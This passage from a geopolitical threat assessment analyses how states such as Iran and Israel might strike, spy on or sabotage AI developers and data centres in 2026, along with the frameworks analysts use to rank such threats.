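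Iran said it attacked Amazon because the company provides cloud services for American military intelligence. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle do share a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract, and Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Washington turned the Gulf's data centres into dual-use sites. But nobody has shown publicly that the damaged buildings held military data, and the second list includes Boeing and a bank, J.P. Morgan Chase, which suggests that Iran wanted to threaten American business in general.

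Iran also wants to show how far it can reach. Style Magazine mentions reports that Iran fired missiles towards Diego Garcia, a joint US-British base about 2,000 miles away. A burning American data centre in Dubai or Bahrain would similarly show investors that the Gulf isn't safe.

Neither motive has much to do with catching up in AI. Iranian officials also do not talk as if they expect an American company to build a superintelligence; Rezaei, for example, talks about the stock market when he discusses AI.

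### What a stolen model would be worth

Iranian intelligence could benefit from a better hacking assistant. OpenAI reported in 2025 that Iranian hackers had tried to use language models for phishing, malware and propaganda, according to *America's Endangered AI* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* article reposted by QOSHE.

To avoid being cut off, Iran's hackers, like Russia's, could use a free Chinese model instead of stealing an American one. Sanctions keep Iran from buying advanced chips openly, and the war has damaged some of its computing facilities, including a data centre at Sharif University. A small team of hackers could manage with little computing power, but Iran could not provide a stolen frontier model to its whole government, let alone use it to overtake a rival.

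The *Foreign Affairs* article warns that training clusters and stores of model weights are especially attractive to foreign intelligence services, and it discusses Iran alongside China and Russia. But its examples of stolen AI secrets involve China and Russia, so it gives little reason to think Iran is as interested in stealing them.

Iran steals research that it can use. In 2018 American prosecutors charged nine Iranians with stealing more than 31 terabytes of material from universities around the world, partly for the Revolutionary Guards. Much of it was journal articles, theses and books, which an Iranian scientist could read on any laptop. Copying a frontier model might involve a similar amount of data, but running the model would take far better hardware.

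Information about a developer's customers is a more plausible target. If American or Israeli officers use a company's models to plan operations, their questions might reveal what they intend to attack, and Iran could act on that information within days. It could also use stolen records to work out which data centres serve the military, and then aim missiles at them.

### What is confirmed about the strikes

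The best evidence comes from Amazon, which said that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged its infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026) dates the attacks to the early hours of 1 March and notes that it was unclear at the time whether Iran had targeted Amazon.

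The damage lasted. In April a second group of Amazon's facilities in Bahrain failed, taking the whole Bahrain region offline. On 15 September Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

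| Date in 2026 | Site | Who reported a strike | Other evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Amazon, UAE | Amazon | Permanent loss of some customer data | Confirmed |
| 1 March | Amazon, Bahrain | Amazon | Whole region offline from April | Confirmed damage from a strike nearby |
| 2 April | Oracle, Dubai | Iranian state media | Dubai denied that any attack took place | Unconfirmed |
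| 21 July | Amazon, Bahrain | Revolutionary Guards | Bahrain said it had intercepted the attack | Disputed |

The claim about Oracle is weak. Dubai's media office said nobody had attempted such an attack, according to ABP Live's *Did Iran Target Oracle’s Dubai Data Center?* (2026), and Oracle had not reported any damage. Dubai's denial isn't conclusive, because it has an interest in reassuring foreign investors. But without a photograph, an outage or confirmation from Oracle, an analyst should not count the incident as a strike.

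The July claim is harder to judge. International Business Times' *Iran Claims Cruise Missile Strike Amazon Data Infrastructure In Bahrain* (2026) notes that Amazon's public status page showed no change in service, but this is weak evidence against the claim because the Bahrain region had been offline since April. CNN treats the July attack as real and says satellite images showed extensive damage to the site, though some of it could date from earlier strikes. Amazon declined to comment. CNN also dates the first attack on the site to 30 April, although Amazon had reported damage in Bahrain in early March.

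None of these statements mentions model weights or a training run, but Iran did serious damage to Amazon's regional cloud business. Amazon spreads its facilities in a region across several zones so that a failure in one doesn't stop the others, and the damage in Bahrain was more than that design could withstand.

### The threats to Stargate and other sites

The threat most clearly directed at a frontier AI company concerns OpenAI's planned data centre near Abu Dhabi, part of its Stargate programme. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate as a target and included a map showing the site beside Al Dhafra Air Base, where American aircraft are stationed (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*).

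OpenAI has less at stake there than the video implies. It planned to take a fifth of a five-gigawatt complex but had not signed a lease more than a year after the announcement, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers*. A strike on the unfinished site would mostly hurt the UAE and whoever had paid for the buildings and equipment.

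Iranian officials returned to the subject in October, when *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from the state broadcaster PressTV, warned that further American attacks could put data centres, AI facilities and undersea cables at risk. The figure in the title resembles the more than $2 trillion that, according to CNN, six Gulf states have pledged to invest in AI with the United States. Much of that money hasn't been spent, so the figure should not be taken as the value of American property within range.

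On 29 November CNN published an interview in which Rezaei threatened to strike data centres that American companies were building in the region if Trump resumed military action. "The heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet," he said (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He predicted a crisis worse than that of 1929. But he named no sites and did not say that anyone had ordered an attack, according to IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*.

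The prediction that Iranian strikes on data centres would cause an American collapse is far-fetched. Stephen N R's *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare* (2026) cites a forecast that the United States will have about half of the global data centre market by 2030, and Iran's missiles can't reach that half. Experts interviewed by CNN also doubted the prediction, and IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026) notes that the Gulf states could suffer considerable losses instead. Those losses may be part of Iran's aim if it wants the Gulf states to lobby Washington.

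Some of the threats are plain propaganda. On 26 November the Iranian news agency Mehr released an AI-generated video of drones attacking the headquarters of Amazon and Microsoft, according to The Daily Jagran's *Iran Threatens US-Linked AI Hubs In Middle East* (2026). The video is evidence of hostility towards the two companies, but not of an ability to strike their headquarters in Washington state.

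### The plan to disperse the Abu Dhabi site

The UAE appears to have taken the danger seriously. Stan relays a Reuters report from 11 September that the country is redesigning the Abu Dhabi project, which was to cover ten square miles of desert, as a network of smaller sites. Planners are discussing underground facilities, blast-resistant concrete and air defences, with the most sensitive military work inside mountains. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

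If the plan goes ahead, Iran's threat will have imposed a cost without a strike on the site. It is less clear how much protection the UAE would get in return. One missile could not destroy a campus of that size, so dispersal would help mainly by ensuring that the buildings no longer shared power lines and other equipment. But the UAE would also have more places to defend and might run short of interceptors.

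Dispersing sites also does little to protect them from hackers. If the same software manages every site, an intruder who gains control of it may be able to disrupt them all.

### Why Iran might or might not hack the owner

A missile is usually a better weapon than a cyberattack for causing lasting damage in the Gulf. Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine's power grid caused outages of six hours at most. Amazon's Gulf data centres were still offline in September, more than six months after the first drones hit them, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Iran caused that damage without the months of secret access that a cyberattack can require.

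A large advantage of hacking is that it could reach targets in the United States, where most of the American developers' computers and staff are and where Iran has no realistic way of bombing them. A cyberattack could also avoid harming the Gulf governments, including Qatar, which is trying to mediate, and Iran could deny it more easily than a cruise missile strike. So Iran's ability to strike Amazon in Bahrain doesn't make it less likely to hack Amazon in Seattle.

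Iran's motive would affect the kind of attack it chose. Secretly degrading a model during training would be a strange choice for a government that wants Americans to feel economic pain, since they might never notice. Wiping a company's computers, taking its service offline or leaking its customers' data would suit that aim much better. Iran also has experience with leaking. In 2024 American prosecutors charged three members of the Revolutionary Guards with hacking Donald Trump's presidential campaign and trying to pass stolen material to the press.

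### Iran's destructive cyber record

Iran has attacked large companies this way for more than a decade.

| Date | Target | What happened | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2011 to mid-2013 | 46 American companies, mostly banks | Floods of traffic on at least 176 days kept customers out of their online accounts | In 2016 the United States charged seven Iranians who it said had worked for the Revolutionary Guards |
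| August 2012 | Saudi Aramco, the state oil company | Malware wiped about 30,000 computers | American officials and a leaked NSA document blamed Iran |
| February 2014 | Las Vegas Sands, a casino company | Malware wiped computers and disrupted the business | The head of American intelligence publicly blamed Iran in 2015 |
| March 2026 | Stryker, a medical equipment maker | A cyberattack disrupted its networks worldwide | Handala, a group that researchers link to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed responsibility |

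Most of these attacks look like retaliation. The bank campaign followed Stuxnet and new sanctions. A few months before the attack on Aramco, malware wiped computers in Iran's own oil industry. Sands became a target after its main owner, Sheldon Adelson, suggested that the United States explode a nuclear bomb in the Iranian desert as a warning. Iran could likewise attack an AI developer because of a military contract or something its chief executive said, regardless of how good its models are.

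The attacks also hit fairly ordinary systems. The malware at Aramco ruined office computers, but the company kept pumping oil. A similar attack on an AI developer might stop its researchers from working for days or weeks while leaving the weights and the training cluster intact. That would be expensive, but very different from secretly corrupting a model.

In 2026 Stryker confirmed that a cyberattack had disrupted its networks. The link to Iran rests on Handala's claim and on judgements about who runs the group. That link is fairly strong, because in March the US Justice Department seized websites that it said Iran's intelligence ministry had used under the Handala name. The *Foreign Affairs* article also cites a count by the security company Palo Alto Networks of more than 60 Iran-aligned cyber groups that mobilised after the war began. The count is a poor measure of the danger, because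 many such groups exaggerate what they have done and some may have little connection with Tehran.

There is no well-documented public case of Iran breaking into a frontier AI developer. Its record gives reason to expect disruptive attacks on American companies in general, but weaker reason to expect one on an AI company.

### How the war changes restraint

Iran has already suffered much of the punishment that would normally deter it. The United States and Israel have bombed it and killed its leader, and the blockade is severely restricting its trade. AFP reports that consumer prices rose by 85.8% in the year to late November. New sanctions over a hacked American company would add little to this pressure.

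Iran's leaders also have little reason to believe that restraint will protect them. Fortune (2026) notes that they came under attack twice while holding talks. A threat of punishment works only if the other side expects to avoid it by behaving well.

But Iran still has a lot to lose. Trump boasted in December that the United States was winning "without even using major force", so it could do more. Trita Parsi, an analyst quoted by AFP, warned that if Iran tried to break the blockade and caused a wider war, its rulers might lose control of the economy and of security at home. Strikes on Gulf data centres could also turn neighbours who might press for a settlement into more active enemies.

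Rezaei said Iran would hit the data centres if Trump resumed military action. That condition suggests he thinks Iran still has something to lose if the present war gets worse, since otherwise he would have no reason to wait.

Waiting also preserves the threat. Once Iran has destroyed a data centre, it can't threaten to destroy it again. A few strikes may still strengthen its position by convincing others that it is serious. Roughly:

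**Weight of the threat = value of the sites still standing × perceived chance that Iran will destroy them**

Suppose data centres worth $10 billion are within Iran's range and American officials see a 20% chance that Iran could and would destroy them. The expected loss is then $2 billion. If Iran destroys $2 billion worth and officials raise their estimate to 60%, the expected loss on the remaining $8 billion is $4.8 billion. Destroying another $2 billion worth might raise the estimate only to 70%, and the expected loss on the remaining $6 billion would fall to $4.2 billion. The numbers are illustrative, but they help explain why a government might strike a few data centres early in a war and then spend months threatening the rest. Each new data centre that American companies build in the Gulf adds to what Iran can threaten, though dispersal and better air defences reduce it.

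Cyberattacks are less useful as threats than physical strikes are, because Iran could lose its access to a target's systems by revealing it. Its hackers therefore have good reason to keep quiet until they act, and an American developer shouldn't be reassured that Rezaei talks about striking buildings and not about hacking.

Peace would reduce the danger of missile strikes more than the danger of cyberattacks. When hackers wiped the computers at Sands in February 2014, Iran was not at war with the United States. An interim nuclear deal had taken effect the month before, and Iran was negotiating to have sanctions lifted.

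## Assessing Israel

Israel is one of the world's most capable cyber powers, but it has the least reason to attack the companies with the most valuable models, because most frontier AI developers are in the United States, the ally it depends on most. Israel has the most reason to attack the AI industry of its main enemy, Iran, but that industry has no frontier developer and little worth stealing.

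### What Israel might want from an American developer

Israel is a small country that fights with imported technology, so it has to worry about losing access to it. One reason Israel might steal an AI model is that nobody abroad could switch it off. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that let 18 allies and partners buy American AI chips almost freely but capped sales to most other countries, including Israel. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, just before companies had to comply, but Israeli officials had learned that an alliance with Washington didn't guarantee them the best chips.

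Israel might also want early warning if an American developer's unreleased model could find flaws in widely used software, since that would put Israeli networks at risk too. It would like to know what American companies plan to build for Gulf governments. And if American officials use a model to prepare for talks with Iran, their questions could reveal what Washington is willing to concede.

Israel has no obvious motive for sabotage. A decisive American lead in AI would probably worry Israel much less than it would worry China, and an outage at an American company could interrupt Israel's own work.

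### Microsoft's decision to cut off a military unit

In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that the Israeli military was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some services, including cloud storage and AI, for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft had found evidence for parts of the report, and its terms of service prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

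Smith didn't name the unit, but a *Guardian* report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre identified it as Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for Israeli military intelligence. Microsoft said it based its decision on its own business records, without looking at the unit's files. A customer that hides the content of its work from its supplier could therefore still be cut off.

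The decision is good evidence that an American company can withdraw AI services from an allied intelligence agency. But it was limited, and Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. Unit 8200 seems to have moved the recordings within days of the August report, and intelligence sources told the *Guardian* that it planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon and the Israeli military did not comment.

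A closed model is harder to replace than storage space, because the customer can't take it to another supplier. Israel has tried to solve this problem by contract. In 2021 it signed Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion deal for cloud services from Google and Amazon. The *Guardian* and the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported in October 2025 that the deal forbids the companies to restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaks their normal terms. Such a clause would give Israel much of the secure access it might otherwise seek by stealing a model, though it wouldn't necessarily protect Israel from an American export ban.

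### Whether a stolen model would be good insurance

Israel has its own AI industry to rely on. The Israeli company AI21 Labs has trained language models and published the weights of some. The *Guardian* reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200 was developing a model trained on intercepted Arabic conversations. An American company's general-purpose model wouldn't have been trained on that material, so the unit would have to adapt a stolen model much as it would a free one.

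A stolen model would also soon lose its value as insurance against a cut-off, because free models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Israel would have to steal about three models a year to stay ahead of the free ones. If the victim had a 10% chance of discovering each theft, the chance of at least one discovery in five years would be 1 − 0.9^15, or about 79%. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that stealing models regularly is a poor way to prepare for a cut-off that may never happen.

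Israel also has unusually good legal access to the people who build AI. Nvidia employs thousands of engineers there, and Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, has an office in Tel Aviv. Israeli officials can learn a lot from ordinary conversations with these employees. An intelligence service could also try to recruit them, which would be easier to hide than a break-in.

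### The Pollard case

The best-documented case of Israeli spying on the United States is that of Jonathan Pollard, a civilian analyst for American naval intelligence. He began passing classified documents to Israel in 1984, and the FBI arrested him in November 1985. His handlers worked for Lakam, an office in Israel's defence ministry that collected scientific and technical secrets.

A 1987 CIA damage assessment, now mostly declassified, found that the Israelis mainly wanted what the United States knew about Arab states, Pakistan's nuclear programme and Soviet weapons. They showed little interest in American military plans or equipment. If Israel has the same priorities today, it would be more interested in what a developer's government customers know than in how the developer trains its models.

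Pollard received a life sentence and spent 30 years in prison. Israel at first called the operation unauthorised and closed Lakam, then acknowledged in 1998 that Pollard had been its agent. The consequences were far lighter for Israel, which continued to receive American military aid.

### Later allegations and Israel's denials

Israel says it stopped spying on the United States after Pollard's arrest. American officials have repeatedly said otherwise, usually without giving their names.

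| Made public | Allegation | Israel's response | Known consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Ben-Ami Kadish, a US Army engineer, had passed secrets to Israel between 1979 and 1985 | Said it had obeyed a ban on spying in the United States since 1985 | A $50,000 fine for Kadish, who pleaded guilty |
| 2015 | Israel spied on the nuclear talks with Iran and shared details with members of Congress | Denied spying on the United States | No announced penalty |
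| 2019 | Israel had probably placed phone-surveillance devices near the White House | Prime Minister Netanyahu called it a lie | None; President Trump said he found it hard to believe |

Only the Kadish case led to a conviction, and it concerned events before Israel's promised change of policy. According to the *Wall Street Journal* report that made the 2015 allegation, the White House found out when American agencies spying on Israel intercepted messages containing details of the talks. This account makes the allegation more credible, and the American spying may help explain why the United States didn't punish Israel openly.

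There is no public evidence that the Israeli state has spied on, stolen from or sabotaged an American AI company's models or research. The nearest case involves NSO Group, a private Israeli company that sells spyware to governments. In 2019 it used the servers of Meta's WhatsApp to infect about 1,400 phones. Meta also develops frontier AI, but NSO was targeting the phones' owners. Israel's defence ministry licenses NSO's exports, but this does not prove that Israel ordered the operation, just as Beijing's tolerance of distillation does not prove that it ordered Alibaba to do it.

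### What Israel could lose

Under a 2016 agreement, the United States provides Israel with $38 billion in military aid over ten years, or $3.8 billion a year. If a model's stolen weights were worth $100 million, Banerjee's figure, Israel's expected loss from stealing them would exceed the gain if the theft created more than a 2.6% chance of losing one year's aid (100 ÷ 3,800). Israel also depends on American weapons, spare parts and vetoes at the UN Security Council, which money can't easily replace.

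An Israeli official who remembered how little Israel lost over the Pollard case might still put the chance of losing aid below 2.6%. But the aid agreement ends in 2028, so a scandal now would come as the two governments had to decide what should follow it. The risk of losing aid may restrain Israel less in later years, since Netanyahu said in January 2026 that he wanted to phase out American military aid within ten years.

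An AI developer could also punish Israel without waiting for Washington. A company that caught Unit 8200 stealing its model could close the unit's accounts the same day, whereas the US Navy couldn't cut Israel off from anything when it discovered Pollard's spying. Other American companies might also close the unit's accounts to protect themselves, so the theft could cause the loss of access it was supposed to insure against.

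### The strike on Sharif University

Israel faces none of these drawbacks when it attacks Iran. Early on 6 April 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran, an air strike hit Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, often called Iran's MIT. In an open letter, Sharif University of Technology (2026) said the strike had destroyed servers and decades of research data at its information and communication technology centre.

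The letter doesn't mention AI. But Iran's Fars news agency said the university's data centre supported the national AI platform and thousands of other digital services, according to Anews' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026). The university's president, Massoud Tajrishy, later said the buildings hit included an AI centre that had spent two years training Persian-language models. Al Jazeera's Arabic service (2026) compared satellite images from March and June and found clear damage to a campus building, though the images can't show what the building's computers were doing.

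The platform was important to Iran but small by international standards. Al-Araby Al-Jadeed (2026), an Arabic newspaper, reports that it served 50 to 60 organisations, hosted more than 20 language models and was due to reach 400 petaflops, a measure of computing speed, by 2026. If that figure refers to the kind of arithmetic normally used for AI, it equals about 1,300 Nvidia A100 chips, fewer than Yandex has in one supercomputer. Even at its planned capacity, the platform would have taken about nine months to complete DeepSeek's 57-day training run.

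### Who attacked it, and why

Iran blamed both the United States and Israel for the strike on Sharif. *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026), a *New York Times* report in The Boston Globe, says that neither had claimed the strike by the end of that day and mentions no denial from either. A week earlier, Israel had claimed an attack on a different Tehran university, run by the Revolutionary Guards, and said the university was used for weapons research (Arab News, *Israeli army says struck Tehran university run by Iran Guards*, 2026). Israel's silence about Sharif might mean that the Americans struck it, or that Israel had a weaker case for doing so.

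Tajrishy believes the attackers wanted to stop Iran from developing AI, but a good alternative explanation is that they were targeting military research. In *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets*, Ramezani (2026) notes that the attackers also destroyed a research institute at Sharif that the United States had sanctioned over alleged links to drone development. An Iranian student newsletter also said that parts of the campus under attack were used for drone research. Amir Rashidi, a cybersecurity specialist quoted by The Boston Globe, thought the university probably had a military role, but said almost any institution in Iran could be described that way.

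The wider campaign also makes it hard to single out AI as the motive. By mid-April, Iran's science minister said attacks had directly hit more than 30 institutions, including a laser laboratory and a public health institute. Press TV's *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026) gives a later official count, with losses of about $1.9 billion. Sharif's president estimated his university's losses at about $53 million according to Al Jazeera, or $48.8 million according to Radio Azattyk's *Ирандагы Шариф университети согуштан 48 млн долларга зыян тартканын билдирди*. Either figure is less than 3% of the total, and the AI computers account for only part of it.

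The strike could also have been a response to Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centres five weeks earlier. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* called those the first physical attacks on public cloud infrastructure and predicted that others would follow Iran's example. But nobody has produced evidence that the attackers chose Sharif for this reason.

So an analyst can be fairly confident that at least one of the two allies was willing to destroy a building that Iran used for AI. This is far too little evidence to conclude that Israel bombs AI projects to stop them from becoming too powerful. Iran was nowhere near the frontier, and a data centre that served government ministries could have been a target even if it had never run a language model.

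It is also unclear how much the strike delayed Iranian AI. Iran can download open-weight models again, but sanctions make the chips hard to replace. In November Sharif opened a centre for AI in the energy industry, according to Press TV's *Sharif University launches energy AI center to boost industrial efficiency* (2026). Some AI work at the university had evidently resumed within eight months, though the state of its computing capacity is unclear.

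### Cyberattacks on Iranian banks and industry

Hackers with suspected links to Israel were damaging Iranian companies and public services long before the war. The best-known group, Predatory Sparrow, has been active since 2021. *Iran-Israel Conflict Spreads to Hacks on Banks, Crypto* (O'Neill and Shahla, 2025) reports that the group claimed to have destroyed data belonging to Iran's national railway, and that others blamed it for disrupting petrol stations and causing molten steel to spill at a steelworks. Like Stuxnet, the attack on the steelworks caused physical damage.

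In June 2025, during an earlier war between Israel and Iran, the group said it had destroyed the data of Bank Sepah. Customers had trouble withdrawing money and paying by card, according to The Record's *Pro-Israel hackers claim breach of Iranian bank amid military escalation*. The next day, the group said it had attacked Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. SecurityWeek's *Predatory Sparrow Burns $90 Million on Iranian Crypto Exchange* reports that the hackers moved more than $90 million into accounts with names mocking the Revolutionary Guards. The hackers almost certainly couldn't get the money out. They then published Nobitex's source code.

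Throwing away $90 million suggests that the group wanted to hurt Iran more than to profit. If it broke into an Iranian AI developer, it might likewise wipe the models or leak them to embarrass the government. John Hultquist, a Google analyst quoted by O'Neill and Shahla, says most attacks of this kind are meant mainly to have a psychological effect. If so, a well-known national AI platform would be an attractive target.

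The link to the Israeli government is plausible but unproven. Many private security experts suspect it, and an analyst at the cryptocurrency-tracing company Elliptic told Fortune (2025) that investigators had repeatedly linked the group to Israeli operatives. But the hackers tend to destroy the technical evidence, and Israel's foreign ministry didn't respond to O'Neill and Shahla's questions. The public evidence for this link is weaker than the evidence connecting Handala to Iran's intelligence ministry.

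Analysts should also be careful not to blame Israel for every cyberattack on Iran. In June 2026 an attack disrupted four Iranian banks, and the statement reported in *Cyberattack disrupts 4 banks, says Iran* (Dincel, 2026) named no culprit. A group called Black Wolves claimed responsibility, and the news site Arab48 (2026) describes the group as Iranian.

Predatory Sparrow's attacks on Iran's railway, petrol stations and steelworks took place in 2021 and 2022, when Israel and Iran were not openly at war. If Israel was behind the group, it was willing to disrupt Iranian infrastructure outside open war. An attack on an Iranian AI company would fit that pattern, though there is no well-documented public case of the group attacking one.

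Israel would face a harder choice over a Chinese developer that supplied Iran's armed forces. The closest precedent is Kaspersky, a Russian security company that discovered intruders in its network in 2015. The *New York Times* reported two years later that they were Israeli intelligence officers, who had caught Russian hackers using Kaspersky's software to search for American secrets and had warned Washington. Israel apparently watched and left the company running. It would have similar reasons to spy on a Chinese developer rather than disable it, since a destructive attack would make an enemy of a major power that had stayed out of the war.

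## Ranking the states by motive, capability and opportunity

All five states can break into foreign companies, and each has some reason to spy on a foreign AI developer. To rank them, an analyst has to combine how much a state wants the result (motive), how skilled and well funded its hackers are (capability), and how exposed the developer is (opportunity). Several published methods do this, and they can produce different rankings from the same evidence.

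### Scoring an adversary

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a standard American method in its 2012 *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*. An analyst rates the adversary's capability, intent and targeting, each on a five-step scale from very low (0 to 4 points) to very high (96 to 100). Capability means expertise and resources. Targeting means how precisely the adversary has singled out the organisation. An adversary rated very low on targeting may have no particular victim in mind, while one rated very high studies specific employees, systems and suppliers, using what it learned in earlier attacks.

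The intent scale is less intuitive because it measures how much harm attackers want to do and how carefully they hide, not how badly they want something. An attacker who disrupts a service and doesn't mind being noticed rates very low. One who gains a foothold to copy or alter specific sensitive information rates moderate. One who stays inside to undermine the organisation's core work later rates high, and one who wants to destroy that work rates very high.

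These ratings suit a power company, for which a blackout is worse than a leak, but they can mislead an AI developer. The theft of an unreleased model might be the worst thing that could happen to the developer, yet a state desperate to steal one could get the same moderate rating as a mildly curious state. Iran flooded American banks with traffic and kept customers out of their accounts, but those attacks would rate low or very low. NIST lets organisations adapt the scales, so an AI developer could rate intent separately for each kind of operation, according to how much the state wants the result.

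On the public evidence, China's capability rates very high, but its targeting of American AI developers is harder to score. CrowdStrike's figures show that China-linked groups favour technology companies. Under NIST's definition, this is low targeting because it concerns a whole class of organisations. A high score would require evidence that Chinese intelligence had studied a particular developer's staff or systems. The developer may already have such evidence, such as employees' reports of odd job offers from strangers.

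NIST then gives three reasons why an adversary might not act. The adversary may lack the skill the attack needs, may not expect to achieve its aim, or may not be targeting the organisation. NIST adds that a lack of skill deters only adversaries who recognise it, so an overconfident agency may still try. Relying on the third reason is risky, because a company may see no sign that a competent spy service has targeted it.

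### Combining the scores

An analyst has to combine the chance that the adversary will try with the chance that the attempt will do damage. NIST allows several rules, including taking the higher score, the lower score or a weighted average, and asks organisations to state which one they used. If a state is almost certain to try to steal a model (98) but has little chance of success (10), the combined score is 98 under the first rule, 10 under the second and 54 under an evenly weighted average.

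NIST's example table for combining the two would rate this threat moderate, which covers 21 to 79 points. Multiplying the two as probabilities gives about 10%, which is in the low band. NIST warns that its numbers are scores based on evidence and judgement, not strict probabilities. A manager who read "moderate" as a 50% chance of theft would overestimate the danger about fivefold.

### Putting probabilities into words

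American intelligence agencies use a stricter vocabulary for likelihood. *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also known as ICD 203, lists seven terms, each with a percentage range and a permitted synonym.

| Term in ICD 203 | Probability | Nearest NIST band |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Very low |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Low |
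| Unlikely | 20–45% | Moderate |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Moderate |
| Likely | 55–80% | Moderate |
| Very likely | 80–95% | High |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Very high |

NIST's moderate band covers three of these terms, so a threat that one analyst calls "unlikely" and another calls "likely" can get the same NIST rating. "Unlikely" also includes higher probabilities than many readers would expect. A 40% chance that a foreign service will try to steal a company's model counts as "unlikely," though few companies would ignore it.

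The terms help only if the analyst says what is likely and by when. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) writes that Chinese intelligence services are "very likely" targeting American AI labs with sophisticated espionage. ICD 203 defines "very likely" as an 80 to 95% chance, but Arnold was writing for a magazine and was not bound by the directive. The claim could also cover anything from studying employees' profiles to breaking into the servers that hold the weights, and each of these needs its own probability.

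Analysts state their confidence in a judgment separately from the likelihood of the event. Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning are, so an analyst can be very confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. ODNI's directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse them. But the directive never defined high, moderate and low confidence, and a research paper from the National Intelligence University found that agencies therefore use the terms inconsistently. A company that receives a "moderate confidence" warning should ask what the agency means by it.

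### Starting from capability or from intent

RAND's method starts from what attackers can do. Its study of model weights (RAND, 2024) groups 38 kinds of attack into nine categories and estimates how likely each grade of attacker is to succeed with each kind. For example, an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while the most capable states would have more than an 80% chance.

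This suits a company planning its defences, because states' intentions change faster than the company can build protections. Arnold notes that secure data centres and protected supply chains take years, while AI models advance within months. A developer that waited for proof of hostile intent would start far too late. Iran's position in early 2026 shows how quickly war can change a government's willingness to attack American companies.

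The method misleads when someone uses it to rank countries. Israel and China can both mount very sophisticated operations, so a ranking by capability would put them close together as threats to an American developer, although Israel has far more to lose from attacking one. Such a ranking can also lead a company to overlook crude attacks, such as the flood of traffic from hired botnets that disrupted DeepSeek's service.

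A method that starts from intent would distinguish Israel from China, but governments hide the evidence it needs. Public statements are a poor guide, and Iran's threats to bomb data centres reveal little about what its hackers plan. Analysts can also mistake an incentive for a decision. The Cipher Brief argues that China has strong incentives to steal unreleased models, then asks whether Chinese hackers have the means, without considering whether the gain is worth the likely response.

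Some methods tie intent to capability. Cyber Prep, a scheme from the American research organisation MITRE, has five threat levels. It places national militaries at the highest level and gives their typical goal as severely undermining or destroying an organisation's ability to do its work. Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, shows the weakness of this pairing, since it is highly capable but mainly conducts espionage.

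A sensible compromise is to use capability to decide how strong the defences should be and intent to decide which assets to protect first.

### How often states spy and how often they disrupt

NIST also lists past attacks among the evidence an analyst should use. Two public datasets give some idea of how often states choose each kind of operation, although neither focuses on AI companies.

The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Data records operations between pairs of rival states. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen used it to count 272 operations between 2000 and 2016. About 54% were espionage, 33% were disruption, and 13% aimed to degrade or destroy the target's systems.

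Espionage probably makes up more than the recorded 54% of operations, because successful spying causes no noticeable outage. Suppose researchers learn of one in five espionage operations and four in five disruptive or destructive ones. For every 100 recorded operations, there would then have been 54 ÷ 0.2 = 270 acts of espionage and 46 ÷ 0.8, or about 58, of the other kinds, making espionage about 82% of the total. These detection rates are invented, but espionage's share would rise above 54% whenever researchers learn of a smaller fraction of espionage than of the other kinds.

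A developer that finds a state's hackers in its network should therefore first assume they came to spy, and revise that assumption as it learns who they are and what they touched. The figures don't measure how likely an intrusion is in the first place, because that would require knowing how many companies each state could have attacked but didn't. The dataset's focus on rivals also makes it a poor guide to spying between allies such as Israel and the United States.

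The European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), maintained by a group of European research institutes, covers more kinds of attacker, including criminals and activists. Its researchers can give one incident several labels, such as data theft and disruption, so its percentages aren't comparable with those from the rival-state data. One of its categories, hijacking without misuse, covers intruders who gained control of a system but aren't known to have done anything further. This is the closest thing to a public count of pre-positioning, but it probably also includes spies the victim caught early.

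No public case shows a state secretly corrupting a frontier AI model during training, but the industry is so young that this is only weak evidence of low risk. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum over the four years to late 2026 provide 24 company-years of observation. If an event has never occurred, a rule of thumb puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate at about three divided by the number of observations. This gives 3 ÷ 24, or 12.5% a year for each company. The true risk is probably far lower, but so short a record can't rule out one that high, even if every act of sabotage had been discovered.

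### How exposed the developers are

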